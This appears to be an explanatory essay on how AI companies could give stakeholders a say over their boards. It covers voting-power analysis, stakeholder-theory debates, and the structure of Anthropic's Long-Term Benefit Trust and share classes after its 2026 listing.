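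An election for stewards needs no such threshold, because the candidate with the most votes can win. But low turnout leaves the election open to capture. If a billion people may vote and fewer than 700,000 do, anyone who can mobilise 350,000 supporters can choose the steward. That could be a political movement, a rival company or someone with many fake accounts. The usual remedy is to limit the vote to people who have shown some commitment.

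At the Wikimedia Foundation, volunteer editors who have contributed enough can vote for some of the trustees, as its directors are called. These voters are better informed than the average Wikipedia reader, and anyone using fake accounts has to do real work to qualify them. But the sitting board has a lot of control over who can run.

In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation had twelve eligible candidates for two board seats. The board checked their backgrounds and references, interviewed them about matters such as judgment and discretion, and put four of them on the ballot. In earlier years it had made these checks after the vote. The Wikimedia Foundation (2025) explained that the new order would ensure that every candidate on the ballot could take a seat, so the board would not have to reject a winner. It also said the foundation needed "a strongly unified board". After the community voted, the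 board still had to vote to appoint the two winners, so the community could only nominate people, and only from the four candidates the board had selected.

Two disqualifications in 2025 led to protests and a review. In July 2026 the board proposed requiring candidates to have at least two years' experience, within the previous six, in one of a list of offices. The list includes seats on the boards of larger organisations and senior volunteer roles on Wikimedia's projects. Kolbe and colleagues point out that ordinary volunteers who hold no office could not stand. The board invited comments and expected to refine the proposal. In response, one editor planned to support almost any active administrator who applied for a qualifying role, so that more people could run for the board later.

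Some vetting is sensible, because trustees handle confidential matters and a good deal of money, and voters cannot check references themselves. But directors who screen candidates for unity can also screen out their critics. The problem is worse for a stewardship board, because it oversees the directors who would do the screening. It would be safer to have an outside panel vet candidates and reject them only on written grounds, such as a criminal record or an undeclared conflict of interest.

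### Members

Membership can turn users into a defined electorate. People join, often by paying a fee or contributing work, and get a vote in return. The GNOME Foundation, which supports free desktop software for Linux computers, works this way. Its members, mostly contributors to the software, elected nine directors from among themselves in 2026. *Final Results* (Andrea, 2026) reported that nobody had challenged the count.

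In a cooperative, members also own the business, and each normally has one vote regardless of how much money they put in. In a user-owned cooperative, the members are the customers. One example is the Associated Press, which local American newspapers formed in the nineteenth century to share the cost of gathering news. The Collective Intelligence Project says newspapers of different political leanings trust the Associated Press because they share ownership of it. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store their health records and decide which research projects may use them. Account holders can join the cooperative and vote at its general assembly.

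A multi-stakeholder cooperative has several classes of members, such as workers and customers, and reserves board seats for each. Eroski, a supermarket group in Spain's Basque Country, divides its governing council equally between workers and customers. Without reserved seats, the larger group would win every election, and an AI company might have five thousand employees and a hundred million users.

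Members have chosen to be involved, so they tend to vote more and know more than users in general, but they are also less representative. People who join an association connected with an AI company may be enthusiasts who want faster progress, or worried people who want it to stop. Either group could take over the membership if the fee is low and few others join.

Members who own a cooperative can sell it, and once their stake becomes valuable they face much the same temptation to do so as any other shareholder. Visa began as a cooperative. Its founder, Dee Hock, persuaded Bank of America, which had created the BankAmericard credit card, to hand the business over to a separate company owned by the banks that used the card. Hock believed a card network would not work if a single institution owned it. Shared ownership helped the network spread, but the company later moved to investor ownership.

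A leading AI company could hardly become a cooperative now, because it needs many billions of dollars and investors who supply that kind of money rarely accept one vote each. But members could still elect one or more of its stewards, as in a cooperative. They would belong to an association with no claim on the company's profits, and would have nothing to gain from a sale of the company.

### Partners

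Partners often know more about a company's operations than any other outsider. A cloud provider can see how much computing power an AI company uses, and a large business customer will quickly notice when a model becomes less reliable. Partners also lose money if the company fails, so they have good reason to watch it closely.

Partners also have the most direct conflicts. A supplier wants to sell the company more at a higher price, and a customer wants to pay the company less. Directors see contracts, budgets and product plans, all of which a partner that competes with the company could use. US antitrust law restricts people from serving as directors of two competing corporations. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest partner, took a non-voting observer's seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit after the November 2023 crisis. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were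 looking into the relationship.

The Linux Foundation, an industry association that supports the Linux operating system and many other open-source projects, shows that when partners control most of the seats, other members can lose theirs. In early 2016, companies that paid $500,000 a year for the highest level of membership chose ten of its directors, and companies at the cheaper levels chose four more. Individual members, who paid $99, had been able to elect two, but that January the foundation dropped the bylaw clause that gave them those seats. The foundation has been successful, and companies that fund open-source software have sound reasons to want a say in it. But individual members held their seats only as long as the companies' directors were willing to leave the bylaws alone.

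The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, gives its partners a smaller role. Several groups each choose some of its trustees. In 2026 its local chapters elected two and its organisation members elected one, according to the Internet Society (2026). The Internet Architecture Board, a committee of engineers, selected a fourth on behalf of the body that writes the internet's technical standards. When one person challenged the election results, the sitting trustees reviewed and rejected the complaint, so even here the existing board made the final decision on who joined it.

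Partners might jointly elect one steward who does not work for any of them, such as a retired engineer from the industry. This steward would bring some of the partners' knowledge of the industry without the most obvious motive to steer contracts, which is to benefit an employer. Partners also need a seat less than the other groups do, since they can write what they want into their contracts or take their business elsewhere.

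### Communities

People who neither work for an AI company nor buy from it have the least influence over it. They may live near its data centres, lose their jobs to its products, or suffer if someone misuses a model. There is no list of them and no obvious electorate. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) suggests democratic oversight of AI development as a partial substitute for releasing powerful models to everyone, since it could spread control more widely with less risk of misuse. The paper does not specify who would do the overseeing.

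One option is to choose stewards by lot. An organiser invites a large random sample of people, most of whom decline or don't reply. The organiser then draws a smaller group from those who accept, so that it matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The people chosen hear from experts, discuss the question over several days and vote, and they usually receive a fee for taking part. Nobody can lobby them in advance or fund their campaigns, and they owe no favours to anyone seeking reappointment.

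The German-speaking part of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Its 24 members are drawn by lot from people who have already sat on a citizens' assembly, and they serve for a year and a half. The council chooses the topics for new assemblies, whose members are also drawn by lot, and follows up on the results. Parliament has to respond to an assembly's recommendations but may reject them. The Collective Intelligence Project cites the council as proof that such bodies can be effective and popular.

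People chosen by lot start with little knowledge of the subject, so whoever picks the experts and writes the briefing papers can influence the outcome. This is a serious problem if the company does both. Stewards also need several years to learn how a company works and which directors to trust, and few people could leave their jobs for that long. A panel chosen by lot may be better suited to selecting stewards than to serving as stewards. It could meet for a week, interview a shortlist and vote, though someone independent would still need to draw up the shortlist.

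Civil-society bodies, such as consumer groups, unions and research institutes, could also each name a steward. They bring expertise and can speak for people who would never attend a meeting. But if the company chooses the bodies, it can pick friendly ones, and it can make them friendlier with donations. The charter would have to list the bodies by name and specify who replaces one that closes down or changes its character, and it should probably exclude any that take the company's money.

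OpenAI has consulted community representatives without giving them seats. In April 2025 it set up a commission to advise its nonprofit on philanthropy. Daniel Zingale, who had worked for several California governors, convened the commission, and its advisers included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. They met with community groups and in July delivered a report on how the nonprofit should use its resources and work with communities. OpenAI responded within days with a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organisations, and in December it announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 of them.

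That is a quick and concrete response by the standards of corporate consultations. But OpenAI chose the commissioners, set their subject and was free to ignore their advice. The commission had no say in who became a director. Meanwhile, the most contentious question about OpenAI that year was how much control the nonprofit would keep over the business, and the company settled it with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

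### The "Shared Code" proposals

Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein tried to combine several of these groups in "Shared Code", their 2024 proposals for the Collective Intelligence Project. They suggest that AI companies start with the structures they already have. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, could add worker-run committees with a say in decisions that managers usually make alone.

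The most ambitious idea from Schneider and his co-authors is a stakeholder council of experts and members of the public, with rotating membership. Executives could refer their most divisive questions to the council, which could use AI tools to collect views from people around the world before making a proposal to the board. The council could have a board seat, which they describe as an extension of codetermination, or a contract with the company, which they compare to Meta's Oversight Board. They also propose evaluation juries, panels of specialists who would score how serious a model's test results are when experts disagree about the limits of acceptable behaviour.

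The case for the council is that neither staff nor specialists can speak for the public on decisions that affect a whole society. But the proposal leaves open whether the council's decisions would be binding and who would choose the experts, and the council's independence depends mostly on who chooses them. A single board seat would also give the council limited influence, because other directors can outvote the person who holds it, as German shareholders can outvote workers, and the council could not give that person orders. A council that could appoint several directors would have much more influence and would be a stewardship board in the full sense.

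No leading AI company appears to have given a council of this kind a board seat since "Shared Code" came out. The closest experiments have been about how AI models behave. In 2023, before the proposals appeared, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. The participants had no say in who ran the company.

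## How can a stewardship board weigh interests that conflict?

Stewards chosen by different groups will sometimes disagree. Suppose an AI company plans to release a model in June, and its stewards can veto releases. Users want the model soon, staff want another month of safety tests, and a partner has already promised the model to its customers. Each group has a reasonable case. The outcome depends partly on how the stewards understand their job and partly on the voting rules, which can matter more than how many seats each group has.

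### Delegates and trustees

A steward can act as a delegate, who votes as the group that chose them would want, or as a trustee, who listens to that group but votes for whatever best serves the company's purpose. The distinction comes from politics, where Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he owed them his judgment as well as his hard work. In the release example, a staff delegate votes for delay because the staff want it. A trustee chosen by the staff first asks whether another month of tests would make the model any safer, and may vote to release it.

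Delegates are easier to hold to account, because the group can compare their votes with its own wishes, but they are bad at compromise. A steward may read confidential test results showing that the group's instruction no longer makes sense, and be unable to explain why to the group. If every steward is a delegate, nobody on the board speaks for people who have no seat.

Delegates also bring all of their group's interests, including financial ones. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's survey of AI law, calls staff and suppliers who have large stakes in a start-up's future profits "superstakeholders". AI companies depend heavily on scarce researchers and on the resources of big technology companies, so these groups can push a company towards profit even when its shareholders have little power. Their delegates would bring the same pressure to the stewardship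 board.

Blair and Stout (1999) point out in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* that company law treats directors more like trustees, since even a unanimous shareholder vote cannot give them orders. But trustees may confuse the company's purpose with their own opinions, and the people who chose them may find it hard to tell when they do.

A company can combine the two roles by letting the groups choose the stewards but requiring in its charter that every steward vote to serve the company's purpose. A single long term frees stewards from pleasing their group, but it also removes the group's main sanction, which is refusing to reappoint them. A company can also separate the roles, with delegates who advise and trustees who vote.

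### Seats and voting power

If stewards do vote as delegates, a group's share of the seats is a poor guide to its influence. Suppose a board has four user stewards, three staff stewards and two partner stewards, and each group always votes as a bloc. Users have twice as many seats as partners. But if a decision needs five of the nine votes, any two groups can pass it and no group can pass it alone, so all three have the same power.

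In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf published a way to measure a group's voting power. The method starts with every combination of groups that has enough votes to win. A group is critical to a combination if its departure would turn the win into a defeat. A group's Banzhaf index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all groups.

| Groups in favour | Votes | Critical if five votes are needed | Critical if six votes are needed |
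|---|---|---|---|
| Users and staff | 7 | Users, staff | Users, staff |
| Users and partners | 6 | Users, partners | Users, partners |
| Staff and partners | 5 | Staff, partners | None, because the proposal fails |
| All three | 9 | None | Users |

With a threshold of five votes, each group is critical twice out of a total of six, so each has an index of 1/3. With a threshold of six, users are critical three times and staff and partners once each, out of a total of five. The index is then 3/5 for users and 1/5 each for staff and partners. The number of seats each group holds hasn't changed, but users now have a veto because staff and partners together have only five votes.

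The effect of raising the threshold further is hard to guess without counting. At seven, a proposal passes exactly when users and staff both support it, so the partners' two votes never make a difference. Banzhaf found a real case of this in Nassau County, New York, where North Hempstead had 21 of the 115 votes on the county board. A majority took 58, and however the other members voted, those 21 votes could not decide the result. At eight, every group in the nine-seat example has a veto, so power is equal again. The index gives each group 1/3, the same as at five, although the board will find it far harder to agree on anything.

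The index also treats every combination of groups as equally likely, but real groups tend to vote with the same allies. If staff and partners both profit from early releases and usually vote together, they will carry most decisions at a threshold of five, and the users' index of 1/3 will overstate their influence. Raising the threshold to six would stop staff and partners from approving a risky release that users oppose, but also from imposing a safety limit that users find annoying. A founder should work through a few likely disputes, as well as calculating the index, before choosing a threshold.

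### A majority that goes round in circles

With three or more options, a majority may have no consistent preference. Suppose an AI company has a $30 million budget gap, and the company board asks the stewards to choose how to close it. The company can raise prices, license data about how people use its product, or cut the service. Members, partners and users have three stewards each, and a simple majority decides.

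Members pay a fixed fee, so higher prices hardly affect them. Partners dislike price rises most because they resell the product. They also want the data, while users would accept a slower service to protect their privacy.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Raise prices | License data | Cut service |
| Partners | License data | Cut service | Raise prices |
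| Users | Cut service | Raise prices | License data |

Members and users prefer raising prices to licensing data. Members and partners prefer licensing data to cutting the service. Partners and users prefer cutting the service to raising prices. Whichever option the stewards choose, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative.

If the stewards vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the option that enters last wins as long as everyone votes for the option they prefer. A chair who wants higher prices only has to hold the first vote between data and cuts. Data wins that vote and then loses to higher prices. Partners who expect this can vote for cuts in the first round, against their real preference. Cuts then beat higher prices in the second round, and the partners get their second choice instead of their last. So the result depends on who sets the order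 and who votes tactically, and is a poor guide to what the groups want. The same thing can happen with three candidates for a seat on the company board.

The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Giving points for first, second and third choices does not help here, because all three options get the same score. But cycles need not be common. Three groups can rank three options in 216 ways, and only 12 of these, or one in eighteen, produce a cycle. The chance is probably higher when the question is who should bear a burden, since each group wants it to fall on the others.

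### Rules for deciding

One remedy is to rank the company's purposes in the charter, as OpenAI does with its mission-only rule for safety and security decisions. If the charter puts users' privacy above the company's income, the stewards must rule out licensing data and choose between cuts and higher prices. Partners and users both prefer cuts, so the cycle disappears. But a strict ranking lets a tiny gain for the first purpose outweigh any loss to the second, so a model could stay unreleased for years because of a trivial risk. A minimum standard avoids this by having the stewards reject any option that falls below it, then weigh the rest freely. They still have to agree on which options fall below the standard.

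Another approach is to give each group a veto over the matters that affect it most. Kustin and colleagues want companies to engage stakeholders according to proportionality and materiality, which would mean giving a group more say in decisions that matter more to it. A users' veto over data licensing would settle the budget dispute in the same way as the privacy rule. But a company can easily grant too many vetoes. If members could also block cuts and partners could block price rises, no options would remain and the company would still be $30 million short.

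*When Should Control Be Shared?* (Meyersson Milgrom, Milgrom and Singh, 2022) analyzes when a veto is worth having. In its model, a manager proposes a project that always shifts some money from a stakeholder to the manager. A good project increases the total amount of money, and a bad one reduces it. The manager knows how much would shift, but the stakeholder only sometimes does. They can bargain over compensation. If the stakeholder has no veto, every good project goes ahead, but so do some bad ones. A veto lets the stakeholder stop every bad project, but the stakeholder may also block good ones for fear of a hidden loss.

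Suppose a plan to automate some work would save a company $10 million and cost its staff $4 million. Staff with a veto should accept the plan in return for $5 million. But if they cannot check the company's figures and suspect that the plan would really cost them $9 million, they may refuse a deal that would have benefited both sides. If another plan would save the company $3 million and cost the staff $8 million, staff without a veto may be unable to stop it.

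A veto is therefore most useful to a group that can find out how a decision will harm it. Meyersson Milgrom and colleagues point to lending as evidence. Banks, which know their borrowers well and can renegotiate easily, put stricter conditions in their loans than scattered bondholders get. So a veto for stewards should come with access to the figures behind a proposal.

In the model, leaving managers in sole control works better where courts can stop managers from demanding money to drop a harmful plan. Without that protection, stakeholders would need vetoes over many more decisions. The protection comes largely from duties that managers owe to shareholders and to people who have contracts with the company. Most people whom an AI system might harm belong to neither group, which strengthens the case for giving someone a veto on their behalf.

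A supermajority rule is less selective, because it makes every kind of decision harder, but it can prevent cycles if the threshold is high enough. With three options, any threshold above two-thirds works, because three majorities of that size must have at least one steward in common. For a cycle to occur, that steward would have to prefer prices to data, data to cuts and cuts to prices, which is inconsistent. In the budget dispute, a threshold of six out of nine is too low, since any two groups can reach it. At seven, all three groups have to agree, and they may not agree on anything. The charter should therefore say what happens if the stewards reach no decision. Some venture capital contracts send deadlocks to compulsory arbitration. Any default will favour some group, which then has less reason to compromise.

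Discussion can remove a cycle by changing the options or people's views of them. In the budget dispute, each option is the last choice of one group. Suppose the stewards talk it over and limit the price rise to customers who buy directly from the company, so that partners now prefer it to cuts. No group now ranks the price rise last, and it beats both other options by two groups to one. But discussion takes time and tends to favour the people with the most information, often the managers.

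If stewards have to publish a written explanation of how a decision served the purpose, members and users can more easily see whether the stewards acted as trustees, and can compare one year's explanation with the next. The stewards may have to leave out trade secrets or details of a security flaw, and lawyers can make any statement too vague to commit anyone to anything. Publishing how each steward voted is riskier, because it encourages stewards to vote for what looks good. A summary of the main arguments on both sides, without names, would give outsiders most of what they need.

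### One goal or many

Some critics think that a company should not try to serve several groups. Michael Jensen argued that a manager who has to serve investors, staff, customers and the community has no way to choose between them when their interests conflict, and can defend almost any decision by pointing to whichever group gained from it. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2015), he proposed that companies settle such conflicts by choosing whatever most increases the firm's long-run value. They would still treat staff and customers well, because a company that mistreats them will eventually lose money.

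This is a serious problem for any charter that only tells people to "balance" interests, as the law on PBCs does. Stewards could also excuse a bad choice of director by saying they had balanced the interests. But Jensen's argument mainly shows that decision-makers need some criterion, and a ranked list of purposes can be one. Long-run value is easier to measure than benefit to humanity, but it is a poor guide to harms that the company will never have to pay for, and those harms are the main reason for having stewards at an AI company.

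R. Edward Freeman, the philosopher whose 1984 book made stakeholder theory popular among managers, thought instead that managers often accept a trade-off too early, when they could look for an option that suits several groups, such as the narrower price rise above. This is good practical advice, and a board with stewards from several groups may be better at finding such options. But sometimes none exists, and someone has to choose, for example, between running a month of extra tests and keeping the company's largest customer.

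### Owners with unlike interests

Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, makes a different objection, based on who owns companies in practice. By owners he means people who both control a company and receive its profits. When owners want different things, they spend more time arguing and forming alliances, and make worse decisions. A majority vote may ignore a minority that has much more at stake, and whoever controls the agenda can steer the result.

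Companies with many owners try hard to avoid conflicting interests among them. Farmers' marketing cooperatives usually handle a single crop, even though handling several would spread their risk. Some leading law firms used to divide profits by age alone, which gave partners no financial reason to work harder but left them little to argue about. Companies with more than a few owners rarely combine investors, workers and customers as owners.

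Hansmann concedes that much of the evidence for this pattern is casual observation. It is also unclear whether the main cost comes from arguing or from bad decisions. Meyersson Milgrom and colleagues add that Hansmann counts the costs of shared control but leaves out the benefits. Lenders, unions and shareholders often have vetoes over particular decisions because their interests differ from the managers'. These vetoes protect them better than board seats would, since other directors could outvote them. This is a good argument for shared control, but it supports a short list of vetoes more than a board of delegates.

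In their work on multi-stakeholder firms, the economists Carlo Borzaga and Silvia Sacchetti argue that excluding a group has drawbacks too, because those in control can then make decisions that harm it. A cooperative with several classes of members may spend longer in meetings but do less of this harm. Such a firm can grow large, as the supermarket group Eroski has, though Eroski's workers and customers probably disagree less than people do about the risks of AI.

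Stewards also differ from Hansmann's owners because they need not receive profits, which makes them more like the people who run a nonprofit. Hansmann thinks nonprofits do well where customers or donors cannot check what they are getting and are too scattered to organise as owners. Famine relief is an example, since donors rarely see where the food goes. The public is in a similar position with AI safety. But people who control an organisation without sharing its profits have less reason to run it efficiently, so pride and professional standards have to motivate them instead.

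### Promises without votes

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, promised that its members would run their companies for the benefit of all stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, looked for signs of change and found that most chief executives had signed without asking their boards. They then read the governance guidelines of the twenty public companies whose chief executives sat on the association's board. Ten had amended their guidelines over the following year, but nine of these had not changed the company's purpose. The tenth, S&P Global, added that attention to stakeholders would advance shareholders' interests.

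Bebchuk and Tallarita attribute this to directors' incentives. In the same twenty companies, stock made up 56% of the average outside director's pay, and none of the companies mentioned stakeholders when explaining how it set that pay. Shareholders can also damage a director's career. One study they cite estimated that the median director at a company facing a contested election lost between $1.3 million and $2.9 million in later income. Other stakeholders have no such power, so directors gain nothing by helping them at shareholders' expense.

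This is a good reason to give stewards a say over board seats, but it also shows that choosing the directors may not be enough. A director whom the stewards appoint but the company pays mostly in stock will still think about the share price. Paying directors in cash would reduce that problem.

But Bebchuk and Tallarita do not recommend this solution. They accept that directors would need different pay and some dependence on stakeholders' votes, but conclude that such reforms have limits and considerable drawbacks. They prefer laws, regulations and taxes, and warn that trust in well-meaning companies could delay such measures. AI companies could cause the same delay by pointing to their stewards when lawmakers propose new rules. Still, a company can appoint stewards while it waits for regulation, and the stewards can support that regulation.

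### The board as referee

Blair and Stout defend boards that serve more than one group, but their reasons count against delegates. They start from what economists call team production. Investors, managers and workers put things into a company that they cannot easily take back, such as money spent on special equipment or years spent learning how the company works. They produce the result together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. If they agree on fixed shares in advance, some will slack off. If they divide the gains afterwards, they will waste effort fighting over them. If one group is in charge, it can take the gains, and the others will contribute less.

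Their solution is to give control to a board that no group commands and let it settle disputes. The board need not be especially good at this. Blair and Stout imagine one so lazy that it wastes half of the gains from working together. The groups may still be better off than under one group's control, if that would scare the others away and destroy nearly all of the gains. Blair and Stout also think that directors' freedom avoids the voting problems that groups with different interests would run into, such as the cycle over the budget gap. *Team Production Revisited*, a later law review article, finds that the theory still describes American company law well, although shareholders have become much more powerful since 1999.

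Under this theory, neither shareholders nor other stakeholders should directly control directors. A staff steward who threatens to replace any director who votes against a pay rise is exercising that kind of control. Stewards fit the theory better when they act as trustees and judge directors by how well they served the company's purpose over several years.

The theory has limits as a model for AI companies. Blair and Stout wrote about listed companies with many small shareholders, and say that a private company controlled by a few investors works differently. In their account, the division among groups need not be fair, because the board has to give each group only enough to keep it from leaving, and a group with more political power may get much more. People outside the team do not have this protection. A town that built roads for a data centre might count as part of the team, but someone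 whom a criminal defrauds using an AI model has invested nothing in the company and cannot threaten to leave it. A board that only tries to keep its team together has no reason to consider that person, unless the charter makes preventing such harm part of the company's purpose and some stewards have the job of watching for it.

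## How does Anthropic's trust choose directors, and what say do employees have?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats. Its trustees choose four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board, and they also choose their own successors. No group of stakeholders elects the trustees or tells them how to vote. Employees elect no directors. But when Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026, it created a special class of stock that gives employees a vote on a few matters, reportedly including disputes over one of the trust's four directors.

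### The 2023 design

Anthropic planned something like the trust almost from the start. Its 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, the company looked for legal weaknesses in the plan with help from outside lawyers, and turned the committee into a trust. Those lawyers included John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, so the account of the trust by Morley and colleagues is well informed but comes from people who helped design it.

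When Anthropic announced the trust, it justified the arrangement by pointing to harms that fall on outsiders. Customers, staff and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but the general public cannot, and AI might do the public very great harm before the law adapts. PBC status did not solve this, because only shareholders can sue or replace directors. Anthropic therefore wanted a shareholder with power over directors and no stake in the profits.

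Anthropic's trust is legally a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose rather than named beneficiaries. It shares the company's purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances this purpose with the financial interests of its shareholders and the interests of the people it affects.

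Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary business. It gave an example of what the trustees might suitably do: make sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to test new models for catastrophic risks, even if a competitor then released a model first. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees advise the company's leaders and choose directors, who oversee the managers who decide how to build and release Claude.

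The trustees also receive advance notice of some major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter in force shortly before the listing: a transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and a transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Trustees who hear of such a plan in time can urge their directors to vote against it.

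Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, goes further and describes the trust as able to block important decisions. This is probably true only indirectly. The trust's stock carries no vote on general shareholder matters, according to the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Unless a private agreement gives the trustees a veto, they have to rely on the directors they choose to block a decision, and those directors may disagree with them.

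### From one director to four

In 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. This was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising milestones, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic said it delayed this because the structure was an experiment and it wanted to be able to correct mistakes before the trust became powerful. It also thought that a young company works best with few people involved in its decisions, and needs more checks as its effects on society grow.

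One of the milestones was $6 billion in total funds raised, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post based on old versions of the charter obtained from the state of Delaware. Anthropic had raised more than twice that amount by November 2024. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the board later grew from five seats to seven, and that the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. Anthropic therefore kept its promise about a year early.

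A right to elect four directors does not guarantee that four are in office. The trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. Jay Kreps, who held another of the trust's seats, resigned in May. All four seats can therefore have been full for only a few weeks. The trustees had still not replaced Kreps on 7 October, when loops published a list of the directors:

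- The trust had elected Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Its fourth seat was empty.
- Holders of common shares had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who also chairs the board.
- Holders of preferred shares, which investors bought in private funding rounds, had elected Yasmin Razavi.

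loops inferred Liddell's place on this list by elimination, because Anthropic had not announced who appointed him.

Directors chosen by the trust hold some of the board's main supervisory posts. Narasimhan and Liddell were the two members of the board's safety and risk committee in October, and Hastings was lead independent director, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

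With one seat empty, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by the shareholders. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. If the trust's directors had wanted to delay a model in October and the other three had wanted to release it, Dario Amodei could have cast the deciding vote. He would presumably have lost that vote on a motion to dismiss him, but he would still have kept his job if the board had tied. The trustees could have ended this disadvantage by filling the seat, so it is odd that they left it empty for about five months while the company was preparing its listing.

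### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, a group of charitable projects. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own replacements.

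Trustees serve one-year terms, and Zinner notes that they can renew them without limit. To appoint someone, a majority of the existing trustees must agree, and they must tell the board's nominating and governance committee in advance. The committee can object or suggest someone else before the appointment, but its right to notice does not allow it to reject a candidate.

Only Shah, who chairs the trust, remains from the original group. The other three trustees in November 2026 were:

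- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy.
- Ben Bernanke, the economist who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment on 9 July.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and former dean of science, who joined in October.

The fifth seat was vacant because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had left it in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

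The trustees own no Anthropic shares and are independent of its managers and investors. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee can still have something to gain from the company. A trustee who hopes to work there later has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who hire. There is no sign that this influenced Cuéllar, but a waiting period between serving as a trustee and working at Anthropic would remove the doubt.

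Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees cover the last three areas well, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. None of them is an AI safety researcher, as Christiano was. Without good advisers, they may struggle to judge whether a director is asking the right technical questions. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

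### Five classes of stock

Anthropic first filed publicly for its listing on 26 October 2026, with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Shares sold at $83 each before trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) reported that the public offering and a private sale to seven partner companies brought in about $119.5 billion before costs, a small part of which went to existing shareholders.

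The company now has five classes of stock. Two carry a right to profits, and the other three carry only voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders, including the co-founders | General matters and three directors. All Class A shares together have 49.9% of the votes. | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
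| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which holds the only share | The same matters as Class A, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | The election and removal of a majority of directors, currently four of seven | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust and the founders hold power through separate votes, so their power can't meaningfully be added together. The trustees alone vote on four board seats. The founders and the Class A shareholders vote on the other three and on whatever else the company puts to shareholders.

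The wording of the trust's right also matters. If the trust could elect only a fixed number of directors, it could lose its majority if the company enlarged the board. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus describes the trust's directors as "a majority of the authorized members" of the board. If the charter says the same, the trust would gain seats as the board grew and keep its majority. The word "authorized" also means that the majority is counted across all seats, including vacant ones.

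### The founders' share

Before the listing, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new class of stock that would give seven co-founders collective control of most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They own Founder LLC, which holds the single Class F share and votes as a majority of them decides. Any four of them can therefore control the vote, as Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC.

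According to Lichtenberg, each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, so the founders' combined stake would be roughly a tenth. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This will not reduce their control, because Class F carries 50.1% of the votes regardless of how many other shares they hold or how many new shares the company issues.

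If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a candidate for director. If 60% of the Class A votes favour the candidate, so do 60% of the Class F votes, and the candidate wins. The public shareholders then decide the outcome, which gives the founders a strong reason to settle the matter among themselves.

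The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have belonged to Founder LLC for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then control the general vote, but the board would also become staggered, so public investors would probably need two or three years to replace all the directors they elect. The trust would still choose the majority of the board.

For now, the founders and the trust can each stop the other from changing the company's purpose, because a charter amendment needs approval from both the company board and the shareholders. The trust's directors have a majority on the board when all their seats are full, and the founders have a majority of the shareholder vote.

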